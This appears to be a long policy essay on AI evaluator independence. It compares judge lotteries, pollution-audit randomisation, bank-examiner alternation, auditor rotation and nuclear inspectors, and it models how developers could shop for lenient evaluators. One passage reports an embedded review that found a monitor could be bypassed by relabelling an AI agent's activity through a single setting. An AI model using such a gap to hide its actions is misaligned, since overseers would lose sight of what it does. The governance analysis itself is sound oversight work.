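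In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, announced a rule for lawsuits that try to block or compel state or federal government action. According to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), courts should choose the judge for such a case at random from the whole district. A Conference committee reasoned that having a courthouse nearby matters less when the ruling could affect an entire state or country. Courts could still send other cases, including ordinary patent disputes between companies, to a single-judge division.

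The policy was also weaker than it first sounded. Anderson and Gugliuzza's *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment “Policy”* describes several days of confusion about its scope before the Conference released a three-page guidance document. The guidance is not binding, because federal law lets each district set its own assignment rules. The chief judge of the Northern District of Texas, where two of the most sought-after judges sat, soon told Congress that his colleagues' "consensus was not to make any change".

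The main objection to the policy is that choosing a judge is no different from choosing a favourable court, which litigants have always been able to do to some extent. Mead replies in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* that choosing a pool of judges still leaves the individual judge to chance, and that the law tolerates choice of court only where it serves some other purpose, such as convenience. The small divisions exist so that people do not have to travel far to court. The state of Texas, which used them repeatedly to challenge federal policy, had no such need.

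Mead's distinction depends on the size of the pool. A litigant who picks a court with two judges has almost picked the judge. The Fair Courts Act, a bill in Congress, would have addressed this by limiting any judge's chance of getting a particular case to 25 per cent. Another bill would have turned the Conference's guidance into law. Neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

Waco's patent cases were still being assigned at random in April 2026, when Albright confirmed that he would leave the bench. He had received just over 130 patent cases in the previous twelve months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026). Three judges in other single-judge Texas divisions had received more, including David Counts of the same Western District. The lottery covered only patent cases filed in Waco, so patent owners could still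 seek a predictable judge elsewhere.

Ganglmair and colleagues saw no clear rise in filings in other courts up to October 2023, and concluded that most of the missing lawsuits were not filed anywhere. That is now less certain, because Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) describes plaintiffs leaving the Western District and filing large numbers of cases in another Texas court. Developers could similarly avoid a lottery for AI evaluators if it applied in only one state, or if the law gave them another way to comply, using an evaluator they had chosen.

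### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Courts differ from AI evaluation in that the parties do not pay the judge. Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat is closer in this respect. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year, and the companies chose and paid the private auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with these audits.

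They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants for two years. About half of the plants, selected at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made three changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant had no control over the money.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of each auditor's measurements.

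In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the real figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

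The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, a moderate reduction that came mainly from the worst polluters. The drop in emissions is the most encouraging result for AI evaluation, because more accurate findings are useful only if they change what the reviewed company does. It depended on a regulator that could punish plants for high readings. Better evaluators might not have the same effect if a developer were free to ignore an unfavourable finding.

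The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because every plant under the new system got all three changes. Auditors might have become honest because a plant could no longer replace them, because it no longer paid them, or because they expected somebody to check their readings. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed eight groups of plants, one for each combination of changes. Each group would have had about 59 plants, probably too few to detect moderate differences between groups.

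The three changes may also have depended on one another. If plants had kept control of the fees, they could have pressured a randomly assigned auditor by delaying payment. If nobody had repeated the measurements, an auditor could have collected the fixed fee without visiting the plant. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015, but the experiment is evidence for the three changes together rather than for random assignment alone.

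Repeat measurement would be easier for AI in one way, because a second evaluator can run the same test on exactly the same version of a model, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But interpreting the result would be harder, because an AI evaluator has to judge what a score implies about real-world danger, while a smoke reading only has to be compared with a legal limit. A second organisation could confirm the score and still disagree about the danger.

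### The American plan to assign credit ratings

The United States nearly adopted a similar system for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker to stop issuers of complex financial products from choosing the agency that gave the first rating. A new board with an investor majority would have assigned an agency to each product. The board could have used a lottery or another method, and could have considered agencies' past accuracy. The issuer could still have bought further ratings from agencies it chose.

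The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced this plan with section 939F. This section required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the problem first. The SEC then had to introduce the Senate's system unless it decided that another would serve investors better. Congress set a deadline for the study but not for the rules.

The SEC's staff published their *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012. They proposed a public discussion instead of recommending the Senate's system or any other. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 but never adopted an assignment system.

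Opponents had raised serious objections. An agency that received work automatically might have less reason to do it well. Investors might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement and do less checking of their own. The board would need to judge which agencies were good, and its members could have conflicts of interest too. Giving more work to accurate agencies could answer the first objection, but it would make the board's judgement more important and so strengthen the last one. The SEC had discretion and no deadline, so it did not have to resolve the disagreement.

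A legislature that wanted an assignment rule for AI evaluators could avoid this outcome by writing the rule into the law itself. It would also have to decide how to treat additional reviews, because a developer that received a critical finding from its assigned evaluator could commission a more favourable review and publicise that. Readers would need to know which review came from the assigned evaluator and which the developer had commissioned.

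### Who would assign AI evaluators

Two proposals would take both the choice and the payment of AI evaluators away from developers, though neither relies on a lottery.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at about $10 million to $50 million per company. Contributions would rise automatically as companies built more. The fund would set standards for assessors, such as experience in red teaming and good security, and assessors could report interference through a protected channel.

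The main weakness of this plan is that companies would join voluntarily. A company that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could stop contributing, and the others might then ask why they should pay for stricter scrutiny than their competitor received.

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues proposed a compulsory version for IVOs. Legislation would require companies to pay in advance, with fees based on the amount and difficulty of the work. One body, which could be part of a government agency or a separate institution, would decide which IVOs were qualified. A fund administrator, attached to that body but separately governed, would collect the money, assign the IVOs and pay them. Neither companies nor IVOs would have any part in governing the administrator.

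A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest would oversee the assignments. IVOs would bid for each review by submitting a plan. The administrator would first judge the bidders' expertise, staffing and security, then compare prices only among those that qualified. If several did, it would share the work among them by rotation or competition. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but could not ask for another just because it expected a harsh review.

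The payment rules would remove another source of bias. An IVO would be paid for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable finding or for discovering more failures. A bonus for each failure would give the evaluator a reason to exaggerate trivial ones.

This plan contains something like all three of the Gujarat changes, since an outsider would assign and pay the IVO, and part of the fund would be reserved for repeating evaluations. However, the committee would use its judgement to choose evaluators, whereas auditors in Gujarat were assigned at random. Using judgement should produce better matches between evaluators and models, but it would also give developers and IVOs a reason to lobby the committee, and it could increase concentration. If past performance counts towards selection, the IVO with the best record will tend to win the next review, improving its record further.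 Kalkar and colleagues would set aside grants for new evaluators, but these would help only if the newcomers then received real assignments.

A lottery among the qualified bidders would leave less to lobby for. The committee would still decide which bidders qualified, but the winner would be drawn at random. Either method would need institutions that do not yet exist, including the fund and the body that designates IVOs.

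### How a draw could work

Suppose a law requires an outside cyber evaluation of every new frontier model, and a public body assigns the evaluators by lot.

The body first defines the pool of qualified evaluators for cyberattack alone. An organisation that is excellent at testing biological risk may know nothing about breaking into networks, so a single pool for all risks would be dangerous. If five organisations apply and two lack the security to handle an unreleased model, three remain in the pool. If the standard for entry is too low, the lottery will sometimes pick an incompetent evaluator, and if it is too high, only one organisation will pass.

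The body then removes evaluators with a conflict of interest, such as shares in the developer or a large consulting contract with it. Past evaluations of the same developer should not count as a conflict by themselves. METR, Apollo Research and AISI have all tested OpenAI's models for loss of control, and excluding them would leave hardly anyone to test the next one. Developers and evaluators should declare conflicts before the draw. Otherwise a developer that drew a strict evaluator, or an evaluator that drew an unattractive job, could claim a conflict to get out of the assignment.

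Next comes the draw itself, which the body should hold in public or by a method that outsiders can check. The uncertainty over Albright's share of cases in Waco shows why. Each model should also get only one draw. If three evaluators remain, a developer has a 33 per cent chance of getting its favourite. If it can withdraw the model, make a small change and submit it again, its chance of getting the favourite in two attempts is:

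$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

Finally, the developer has a short time to challenge the result of the lottery, but only with new evidence that the evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a required qualification. Lawyers in American jury trials can reject some jurors without giving a reason. Giving developers the same right would defeat the purpose of a lottery among three evaluators, because a developer could always reject the strictest one.

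Developers must also be unable to opt out of the lottery. Many patent owners stopped suing in Waco when they could no longer choose the judge, and developers could likewise stop inviting evaluators if outside review is voluntary. California's law on IVOs does not require developers to use one, so adding a lottery to it might mostly attract developers that had little to fear from any evaluator.

### Small pools

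Waco's lottery had about a dozen judges, but far fewer organisations evaluate AI models for any given type of risk, and each conflict of interest makes the pool smaller. If three evaluators are qualified and one has a conflict, a random draw gives the developer an even chance of getting whichever of the other two it prefers.

| Qualified evaluators | Left after one conflict | Chance of drawing the developer's favourite |
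|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 9% |
| 5 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |

Odds of 50 per cent would not have deterred the patent owner in the earlier example, because the expected value of getting Albright would still have been $50,000, well above the $20,000 cost of filing in Waco. A field would need at least four evaluators without conflicts to meet the 25 per cent limit in the Fair Courts Act, and nine to match the 11 per cent in Waco.

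No field of AI risk seems close to this. SecureBio might have been the only candidate in a draw to test the Astra models' biological capabilities. Published tests suggest there are two candidates for cyberattack and three for loss of control. Both counts include AISI, a British government institute that an American fund could not order to take a case. Without AISI, there would be one candidate for cyberattack and two for loss of control. Other organisations could probably qualify if there were steady work, but they would need time to build their tests.

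A developer could also shrink the pool deliberately. Suppose it offers the strictest of three evaluators a generous consulting contract. If the evaluator accepts, it has a conflict of interest and drops out of the draw. The developer then avoids the strictest review without influencing any findings. A simple defence is to bar everyone in the pool from selling other services to developers. Kalkar and colleagues recommend such a ban for a different reason, to stop IVOs from softening their findings to win advisory work.

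Random assignment also does less to prevent familiarity when the pool of evaluators is small. If two evaluators share the work and a developer releases six models a year, each will evaluate about three of them on average. The developer and the evaluators will still get to know each other and have a reason to stay on good terms, though the evaluators would no longer need the developer's invitation.

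In a field with only two evaluators, random checks would be more useful than random assignment. One evaluator would review the model, and a draw would decide whether the other repeated part of the work. Much like the auditors in Gujarat, the first evaluator would not know in advance which of its findings would be checked. If the second evaluator checked one review in five, the extra cost would be modest, and a careless or biased evaluator would still run a real risk of exposure. Such checks would not work with only one evaluator, which is when they are most needed.

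### The loss of expertise

A lottery ignores differences in skill among the organisations it treats as qualified. Under Waco's lottery, most new patent cases went to judges with less patent experience than Albright. Ganglmair and colleagues describe the change as a move from fast decisions by a possibly biased expert to slower, possibly less biased decisions by generalists.

Suppose three evaluators find a certain dangerous ability in a model 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time. The results depend on who makes the assignment:

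| Assignment rule | Chance of finding the ability |
|---|---|
| A committee always picks the best evaluator | 90% |
| A weighted draw gives them odds of 50, 30 and 20 per cent | 81% |
| An even draw | 77% |
| The developer picks the weakest | 60% |

In this example, an even lottery is much better than letting a developer choose in its own interest and much worse than letting a well-informed committee choose. Someone who trusts the committee to recognise the best evaluator and resist lobbying should prefer the committee. A weighted draw is a compromise, but it also requires somebody to rank the evaluators, and there is little reliable data to base a ranking on.

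The difference between the evaluators would matter less if the entry standard were higher. If the weakest of the three had to find the ability 75 per cent of the time before it could join the pool, an even draw would find it about 82 per cent of the time. The body running the lottery would probably gain more from testing applicants' competence than from adjusting the odds. It could give each applicant a model with a hidden ability that the body already knows about, and check whether the applicant finds it.

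Some tests require skills too specialised to assign by lottery. For example, a model that designs viral proteins may need a test that only one company knows how to run. The lottery could then select an organisation to be responsible for the overall finding, and that organisation would hire the specialist to run the test. Kalkar and colleagues allow for specialist subcontractors under a single accountable lead. The specialist would still influence the result, but it would not decide alone how dangerous the model was.

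### Successor models as related cases

AI has a close equivalent to the related cases in Waco's exception, because developers often release new versions of existing models. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within three months, and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed Mythos 5 about as quickly. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at the leading companies. They argue that an updated model needs a new review, but do not settle whether the same evaluator should do it.

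The evaluator that tested a model is well placed to test its successor, because it already knows how the model behaves, has tools that work with it and can measure exactly what has changed. A new evaluator might spend most of a ten-day test learning what the previous one already knew. But if every successor counts as a related model and keeps the same evaluator, a developer that draws a lenient one could keep it for years by presenting each new model as an update. A developer with a strict evaluator would give its next model a new name to get a different one.

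The rule should therefore depend on how much the model has changed, not on its name or the developer's wishes. For example, a new draw could be compulsory if the developer had retrained the model from scratch, or if the model scored far higher on a standard set of tests. The boundary would be difficult to set. The name GPT-6.2 Astra suggests a modest update, but the first results from a new version can reveal abilities that people would not expect from a small change in version number.

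The stricter Texas rule of 2024 suggests a way to handle disputes. The evaluator from the previous review would also review the successor model only if someone other than the developer and that evaluator agreed that the two models were closely related. In Texas, the judge who would give up the case makes this decision. For AI, the body running the lottery would be a better choice than the newly drawn evaluator, who might want to keep the work or be glad to avoid it.

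The first model that each developer submitted under a lottery would need a fresh draw, even if it were only a small update to one that an evaluator already knew well. Anthropic and OpenAI have already chosen their embedded evaluators, and if those evaluators' existing work gave them a claim to the next model in each family, the lottery would begin by preserving the developers' own choices. Albright kept so many cases for a similar reason. Patent owners had chosen him before the order, and their later lawsuits were related to those earlier ones.

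## Rotating evaluators

A lottery stops a developer from picking its evaluator, but the two may still work together for years if the same evaluator tests each new version of a model. Rotation limits this by requiring a change of evaluator after a fixed term.

Rotation ends the relationship before the evaluator becomes too comfortable, and brings in someone who may notice what the previous evaluator overlooked. It also discards much of what the previous evaluator had learned. METR's first embedded review at Anthropic, in March 2026, suggests that both a fresh look and detailed knowledge are valuable. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the reviewer found that one monitoring system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's activity and hid it from the monitor. METR said some of the flaws the reviewer found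 would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But the reviewer was also new to working inside the company, and found the flaws in three weeks.

A rotation rule can require replacing either the reviewers or the organisation they work for. New staff from the same organisation can read its files and ask their predecessors questions, but they inherit its methods, its funders and its need for future access. A new organisation has its own methods, but it has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

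Rotation determines when the evaluator changes, but not who replaces it. If the developer picks the replacement, each change is another opportunity for evaluator shopping, and the developer no longer has to explain why it is dropping a strict evaluator.

### Bank examiners who take turns

The strongest evidence on alternating reviewers comes from state-chartered banks in the US, which are licensed by a state rather than by the federal government. Each is supervised by its state and by a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures customers' deposits. State and federal supervisors used to examine many of these banks at the same time. A 1994 law intended to reduce the burden on banks led the supervisors to take turns, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones.

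*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Banks have some choice of supervisor because they can change their charter, so a simple comparison of supervisors might not show whether low ratings came from strict supervision or weak banks. The fixed schedule avoids this problem because federal examiners arrive when their turn comes, regardless of the bank's health. Over many examinations, federal and state supervisors should therefore see banks in similar health.

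Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and then give it an overall rating. A bad rating can make deposit insurance more expensive. Only banks rated 1 or 2 overall could take part in the alternation, so the results show how examiners treat fairly healthy banks that may be getting into trouble.

Federal examiners were stricter. They made 62 per cent of all downgrades, and 69 per cent of those that lowered a bank's rating to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after a state one. Federal and state examiners differed most over the quality of management, where they probably have the most discretion.

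Banks also held more capital, reported more overdue loans and earned lower returns while federal examiners were in charge. Some of these figures started to change in the two quarters before a federal examination, which suggests that banks were preparing for the stricter examiner. Lending grew at the same rate under both sets of examiners, so federal strictness does not seem to have reduced credit, at least in the short run.

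The difference in ratings does not show whether federal examiners were too harsh or state examiners too lenient, but other evidence in the study suggests that state leniency delayed corrective action. States with a wider gap had more bank failures, and individual banks with a gap one standard deviation wider were about 40 per cent more likely to become severely distressed later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not prove leniency caused the trouble. Lucca worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of one of the federal regulators in the comparison, which is a reason for some caution about the interpretation, though less so about the counts of downgrades.

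State examiners seem to have been lenient mainly out of concern for the local economy. A rise of one standard deviation in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by about half. Resources mattered too, since states that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in finance. Examiners from the more lenient states were less likely to move into such jobs.

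An AI evaluator could likewise be lenient without being captured. For example, a national institute might hesitate to criticise a developer that was about to build data centres in its country. Replacing the institute's staff would not remove that pressure, but alternating with an institute from another country might reveal its effects.

### Less scrutiny than before

Alternation also meant that the stricter examiner inspected each bank less often. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks before and after alternation began, with similar federally chartered banks as a control group. Ratings became more favourable, and banks reported fewer bad loans. The comparison assumes that the stricter supervisor's view had prevailed when both examined a bank together, which is plausible but hard to check.

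A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, describes a possible defence of divided supervision, which is that banks might tell the gentler of two supervisors more because they fear the stricter one. Agarwal and colleagues reply that banks already had both supervisors before the two began alternating. Alternation therefore could not have added this benefit, but it did halve the number of federal examinations.

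Whether rotating AI evaluators helps depends on the arrangement it replaces. If a developer has always used one lenient evaluator, alternating with a strict one would be an improvement. If two evaluators already test every model, having them take turns would save money but leave some models untested by the stricter one.

Alternation did not stop banks from shopping for lenient examiners either. More new banks opened in, or moved to, states whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones. Federal examiners still examined these banks half the time, but the banks could choose which state's examiners did the rest.

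### Changing the audit partner or the audit firm

Company auditing has tried rotating both the lead partner and the whole audit firm. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must step aside after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates these auditors, asked for comments on requiring companies to change firms as well. Companies and audit firms objected to the cost, the House of Representatives voted to forbid such a requirement, and the board dropped the idea.

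FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014) describes a European Union rule that requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. The limit can rise to 20 years if the company invites other firms to bid for the work, or to 24 if two or more firms audit it jointly. The company still chooses its next auditor, so the rule limits auditors' familiarity with their clients much more than it limits companies' ability to shop for a lenient auditor.

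Italy is a good place to compare the two kinds of rotation, because it has required companies to change audit firms since 1975 and audit partners since 2006. In *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio looked for signs of audit quality in companies' reported earnings. By this measure, quality seemed to improve after a change of partner, and changing the firm as well brought no further improvement. Their summary, *Empirical evidence*, adds that investors' view of the earnings also improved after the partner changed.

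Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about European companies after the EU reform. He studied key audit matters, the issues an auditor's report identifies as most important in that year's audit. Changing the audit firm brought a fresh look at these issues, but changing only the partner within the same firm had little influence.

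Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. Audit firms standardise their work, so a new partner may keep the same list of issues but examine each one more sceptically. A new firm may write a different list without making the company's accounts any more accurate. Similarly, a new AI evaluator would probably run different tests, while new staff at the existing evaluator might run the same tests but question the results more. A regulator worried about blind spots in the tests should therefore prefer to change the organisation. If it is more worried about friendships between evaluators and developers, changing the staff may be enough.

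Rotation can also lower quality around the time of a change. In the Netherlands, auditors were more likely to make errors in their first year with a client. Firms also charged large clients less for that year, when the auditors had the most to learn.

### The last years of a term

Until reforms in the mid-2000s, Italian companies appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice. Sissons and Trombetta (2014), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, point out that the auditor had a reason to seek reappointment at the end of the first and second terms. In the third term, it had no renewal to lose, so it should have been most independent then. Listed companies now appoint a firm for a single nine-year term, which they cannot immediately renew.

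But an auditor with little time left also has less reason to learn about the client. In Italy, an audit partner must leave a client after seven years and the firm after nine, so a partner who follows a full seven-year term has only two years. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality among clients whose partners had these shorter terms. They suggest that such partners gain less from learning about the client, receive too little of their predecessors' unwritten knowledge, and expect too little checking by their successors.

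EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon*, a summary from an EU-funded project, attributes the problem to badly coordinated rules rather than rotation itself. Italy could avoid the two-year remainder by making the firm's term a multiple of the partner's. An AI rule that limited how long both staff and organisations could serve would need similar coordination. For example, if an organisation could serve for three years, an 18-month limit on lead evaluators would allow two full terms, but a two-year limit would leave the second lead with one year.

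The EU also hoped that firm rotation would make the audit market less concentrated. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* sets out arguments on both sides: smaller firms get more chances to compete when large companies have to change auditors, but the largest firms have more money to spend on winning those clients. In AI, rotation could give new evaluators experience if someone assigned them real reviews. If developers chose their own evaluators, they might just alternate between the two best-known organisations.

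### Inspectors who live near the plant

Embedded AI evaluators work rather like the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who are based at nuclear sites and live nearby. The NRC rotates individual inspectors but remains the inspecting organisation. An inspector can stay at one site for only a limited time, but an earlier NRC policy sets no limit on the number of sites where someone can serve. The agency can therefore keep an inspector's general expertise, although it loses some knowledge of the particular plant.

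The limit for resident inspectors used to be seven years. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) supported a longer limit because having to move at least every seven years made the jobs harder to fill. The commission approved an increase to ten years in September 2025 (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). An NRC paper (1997) had already reported that resident inspectors had become less experienced on average, and that the rate at which they left had risen in each of the previous four years.

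NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) gives the current rules for inspectors at certain nuclear fuel plants. Several of them deal with the weaknesses of rotation:

- A new inspector typically works alongside the old one for about three months.
- Each inspector spends at least one week a year inspecting another site, to stay objective.
- A promotion does not restart the ten-year clock, and inspectors should not normally return to the same plant later.
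- Inspectors spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, at weekends or on holidays, and avoid a predictable pattern.

These rules take fewer resources than replacing a whole organisation, but they still require enough staff. The NRC reported that seven of its resident offices were less than 90 per cent staffed in 2025, even though staffing had improved. It also missed its target for giving inspectors experience at other sites, and attributed this to a government shutdown.

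The NRC's system fits AI evaluation only in part. The agency's authority comes from law, and a plant's owner cannot replace it with another regulator. The main danger is that an individual inspector becomes too friendly with the plant's staff, and moving the inspector addresses that. An organisation that evaluates AI models depends on the developer for access, so its new staff would have the same reason as their predecessors to stay on good terms with the developer.

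### How long an AI evaluator should stay

The rotation terms used in other fields would span many AI model releases. The table shows how many models one developer would release during each term if it released one every two months, the average that Kalkar and colleagues cite.

| Rule | Term | Models released |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating examiners at larger US banks | 1 year | 6 |
| Single appointment of an Italian audit firm before the reforms | 3 years | 18 |
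| US audit partner | 5 years | 30 |
| EU audit firm, basic limit | 10 years | 60 |
| NRC resident inspector | 10 years | 60 |

A three-year term would be short for an auditor, but for an AI evaluator it could cover 18 models, and the technology might change completely in that time. A very short term, however, would force the evaluator to leave just as it was becoming useful.

Suppose a new evaluator has a 60 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw in the first model it tests, 75 per cent in the second and 85 per cent in each of the next four. After that, its chance falls by 1 percentage point with each model as its methods become familiar and its staff grow less critical.

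| Length of term | Models | Average chance of finding a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 73.3% |
| 1 year | 6 | 79.2% |
| 20 months | 10 | 80.5% |
| 3 years | 18 | 78.7% |

In this example, any term from one to three years works about equally well, and six months is clearly too short. The best term depends on how fast familiarity does harm. If the chance fell by 3 points with each model instead, a three-year term would average only 70 per cent, and a term of a little over a year would be best. Nobody has measured either rate for AI evaluators, so a regulator would do better to start with a term of one or two years and adjust it than to copy the term used in auditing.

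The average also leaves out flaws that pass from one model to the next. If an evaluator's tests cannot detect such a flaw, the evaluator could miss it 18 times in a three-year term, compared with six times in a one-year term. This is a strong argument for changing evaluators fairly often, provided the next one uses different tests.

A law could also define an evaluator's term by the number of assessments. At the two assessments a year in the proposed FRONTIER AI Act, an evaluator would do only six in three years. It might need most of that time to learn the developer's systems, whereas an embedded evaluator who was there every day could learn them much sooner.

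### Timing a release for a lenient evaluator

A developer can easily exploit a predictable rotation because it decides when to release a model, whereas banks could not easily postpone a federal examination. Suppose three evaluators are qualified to test for cyberattack capabilities, and they take turns evaluating a developer's models in a fixed order. A developer that releases a model every two months would never have to wait more than four months for the most lenient evaluator. It could submit minor updates to the two stricter evaluators and keep its most dangerous model for the most lenient one.

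A developer would wait for a lenient evaluator only if the delay cost less than the lenient review was worth. If each month costs the developer $20 million and a lenient review is worth $50 million, it would wait two months but not three. OpenAI's handling of Astra showed that a delay of weeks is realistic. If each evaluator served for a year, avoiding a strict one could take up to two years, which few developers could afford. Longer terms therefore make it harder to wait out a strict evaluator, but they give the developer and the evaluator more time to become familiar with each other.

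A public body could keep the order secret and announce the next evaluator only after the developer had submitted its model. But if all three evaluators had to serve once before any served again, the developer's chance of getting the most lenient one would rise from one in three at first to one in two after one stricter evaluator had served. After both stricter evaluators had served, the developer would be certain to get the lenient one next.

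The body could avoid this by drawing from all three evaluators each time and excluding one only when it reached its term limit. The developer would then have a one-in-three chance of getting the most lenient evaluator, or one in two while a stricter one was excluded. All three would need confidentiality agreements and security checks in advance, because a late announcement would leave no time to arrange them.

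It would be better still to assign the evaluator when the developer starts training a model, and keep that evaluator through the model's release. Delaying the release would then not get the developer a different evaluator. The developer could still delay the start of training, but this would leave expensive computers idle or force it to rearrange its research. The developer would also have to guess, months in advance, which model would turn out to be dangerous.

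Unannounced checks can also make a known evaluator less predictable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* includes them among its options, with the evaluator choosing the timing. An embedded evaluator could examine a monitoring system on any day, much as nuclear inspectors vary their night visits. This would prevent the developer from tidying up just before the check, as banks seem to have done before federal examinations.

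Kalkar and colleagues' proposal for IVOs includes "transparent rotation" as one way to distribute reviews when several organisations qualify. They want to stop the fund administrator from favouring incumbents or choosing on price alone. They do not set a maximum term, so the proposal would mainly share out work rather than end long relationships. If the administrator published the order in advance, developers could time their releases around it. The administrator should publish the rules beforehand and the result of each draw afterwards, but not name the next evaluator in advance.

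### Handing over without starting again

The outgoing and incoming evaluators could review one model together. If a term covered 12 models, one joint review would add about 8 per cent to the number of paid reviews. The incoming evaluator would learn how the developer's systems work from someone who had already tested them. Knowing that another organisation would soon see its work should also discourage the outgoing evaluator from being careless at the end of its term.

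The outgoing and incoming evaluators would have to record their conclusions separately before comparing them. Otherwise the new evaluator might adopt its predecessor's assumptions and lose much of the fresh perspective that justified the change.

After the handover, the outgoing evaluator could remain available for specific technical questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for former employees of AI companies. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, those who left recently could work on a narrow part of an audit as subcontractors but not lead it.

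If a field has only one qualified organisation, as may be true of biology, the only option is to rotate that organisation's staff. METR reportedly has a team of six at Anthropic, and could replace two of them every six months. Nobody would stay longer than 18 months, and four of the six would always have at least six months' experience inside the company. This would work less well for a small evaluator with only one or two specialists in a subject.

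Evaluators who moved from one developer to another would also take confidential knowledge with them. A nuclear inspector can usually apply lessons from one plant at the next, but Anthropic would not want a METR researcher to arrive at OpenAI knowing details of Anthropic's training methods. A gap between the two assignments would reduce the risk, but it would keep a scarce expert away from useful work unless the researcher spent that time on publicly available models.

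Any rule would also have to specify when the first term began. METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk assessment in October 2025, a year before its current team started work inside the company. Under a three-year limit, METR could stay until autumn 2029 if only embedded work counted. It would have to leave in October 2028 if its earlier reviews counted too, as earlier service at a site does for a promoted nuclear inspector.

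## Using several evaluators on the same model

A panel has several evaluators test the same model at the same time and combines their findings by a fixed rule. It can catch a mistake before the model is released, provided its members do not all make that mistake. Under rotation, the mistake might not be caught until a year later, because the second evaluator starts only after the first has left.

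### Majority and veto

Suppose three evaluators each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time whether a model is too dangerous to release, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If three evaluators are each right 80 per cent of the time and judge independently, their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five such evaluators, the figure rises to 94.2 per cent. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. When members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger panel's majority vote is more reliable. Adding members makes the vote less reliable if each is more likely to be wrong. For example, three evaluators who are each right only 40 per cent of the time have a majority that is right 35.2 per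 cent of the time.

A regulator that mainly fears dangerous releases could let any one of three evaluators block a model. If each evaluator is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three would miss a dangerous model only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). But a safe model would need three correct verdicts, so the panel would block 48.8 per cent of safe models (1 − 0.8³).

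| Who must object to block a model | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models that the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator, working alone | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.8% |

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared organisations where a project needs any one person's approval with organisations where it needs everyone's. Requiring everyone's approval stops more bad projects but also more good ones, so the better structure depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer that can publish whichever finding it likes in effect needs only one evaluator's approval.

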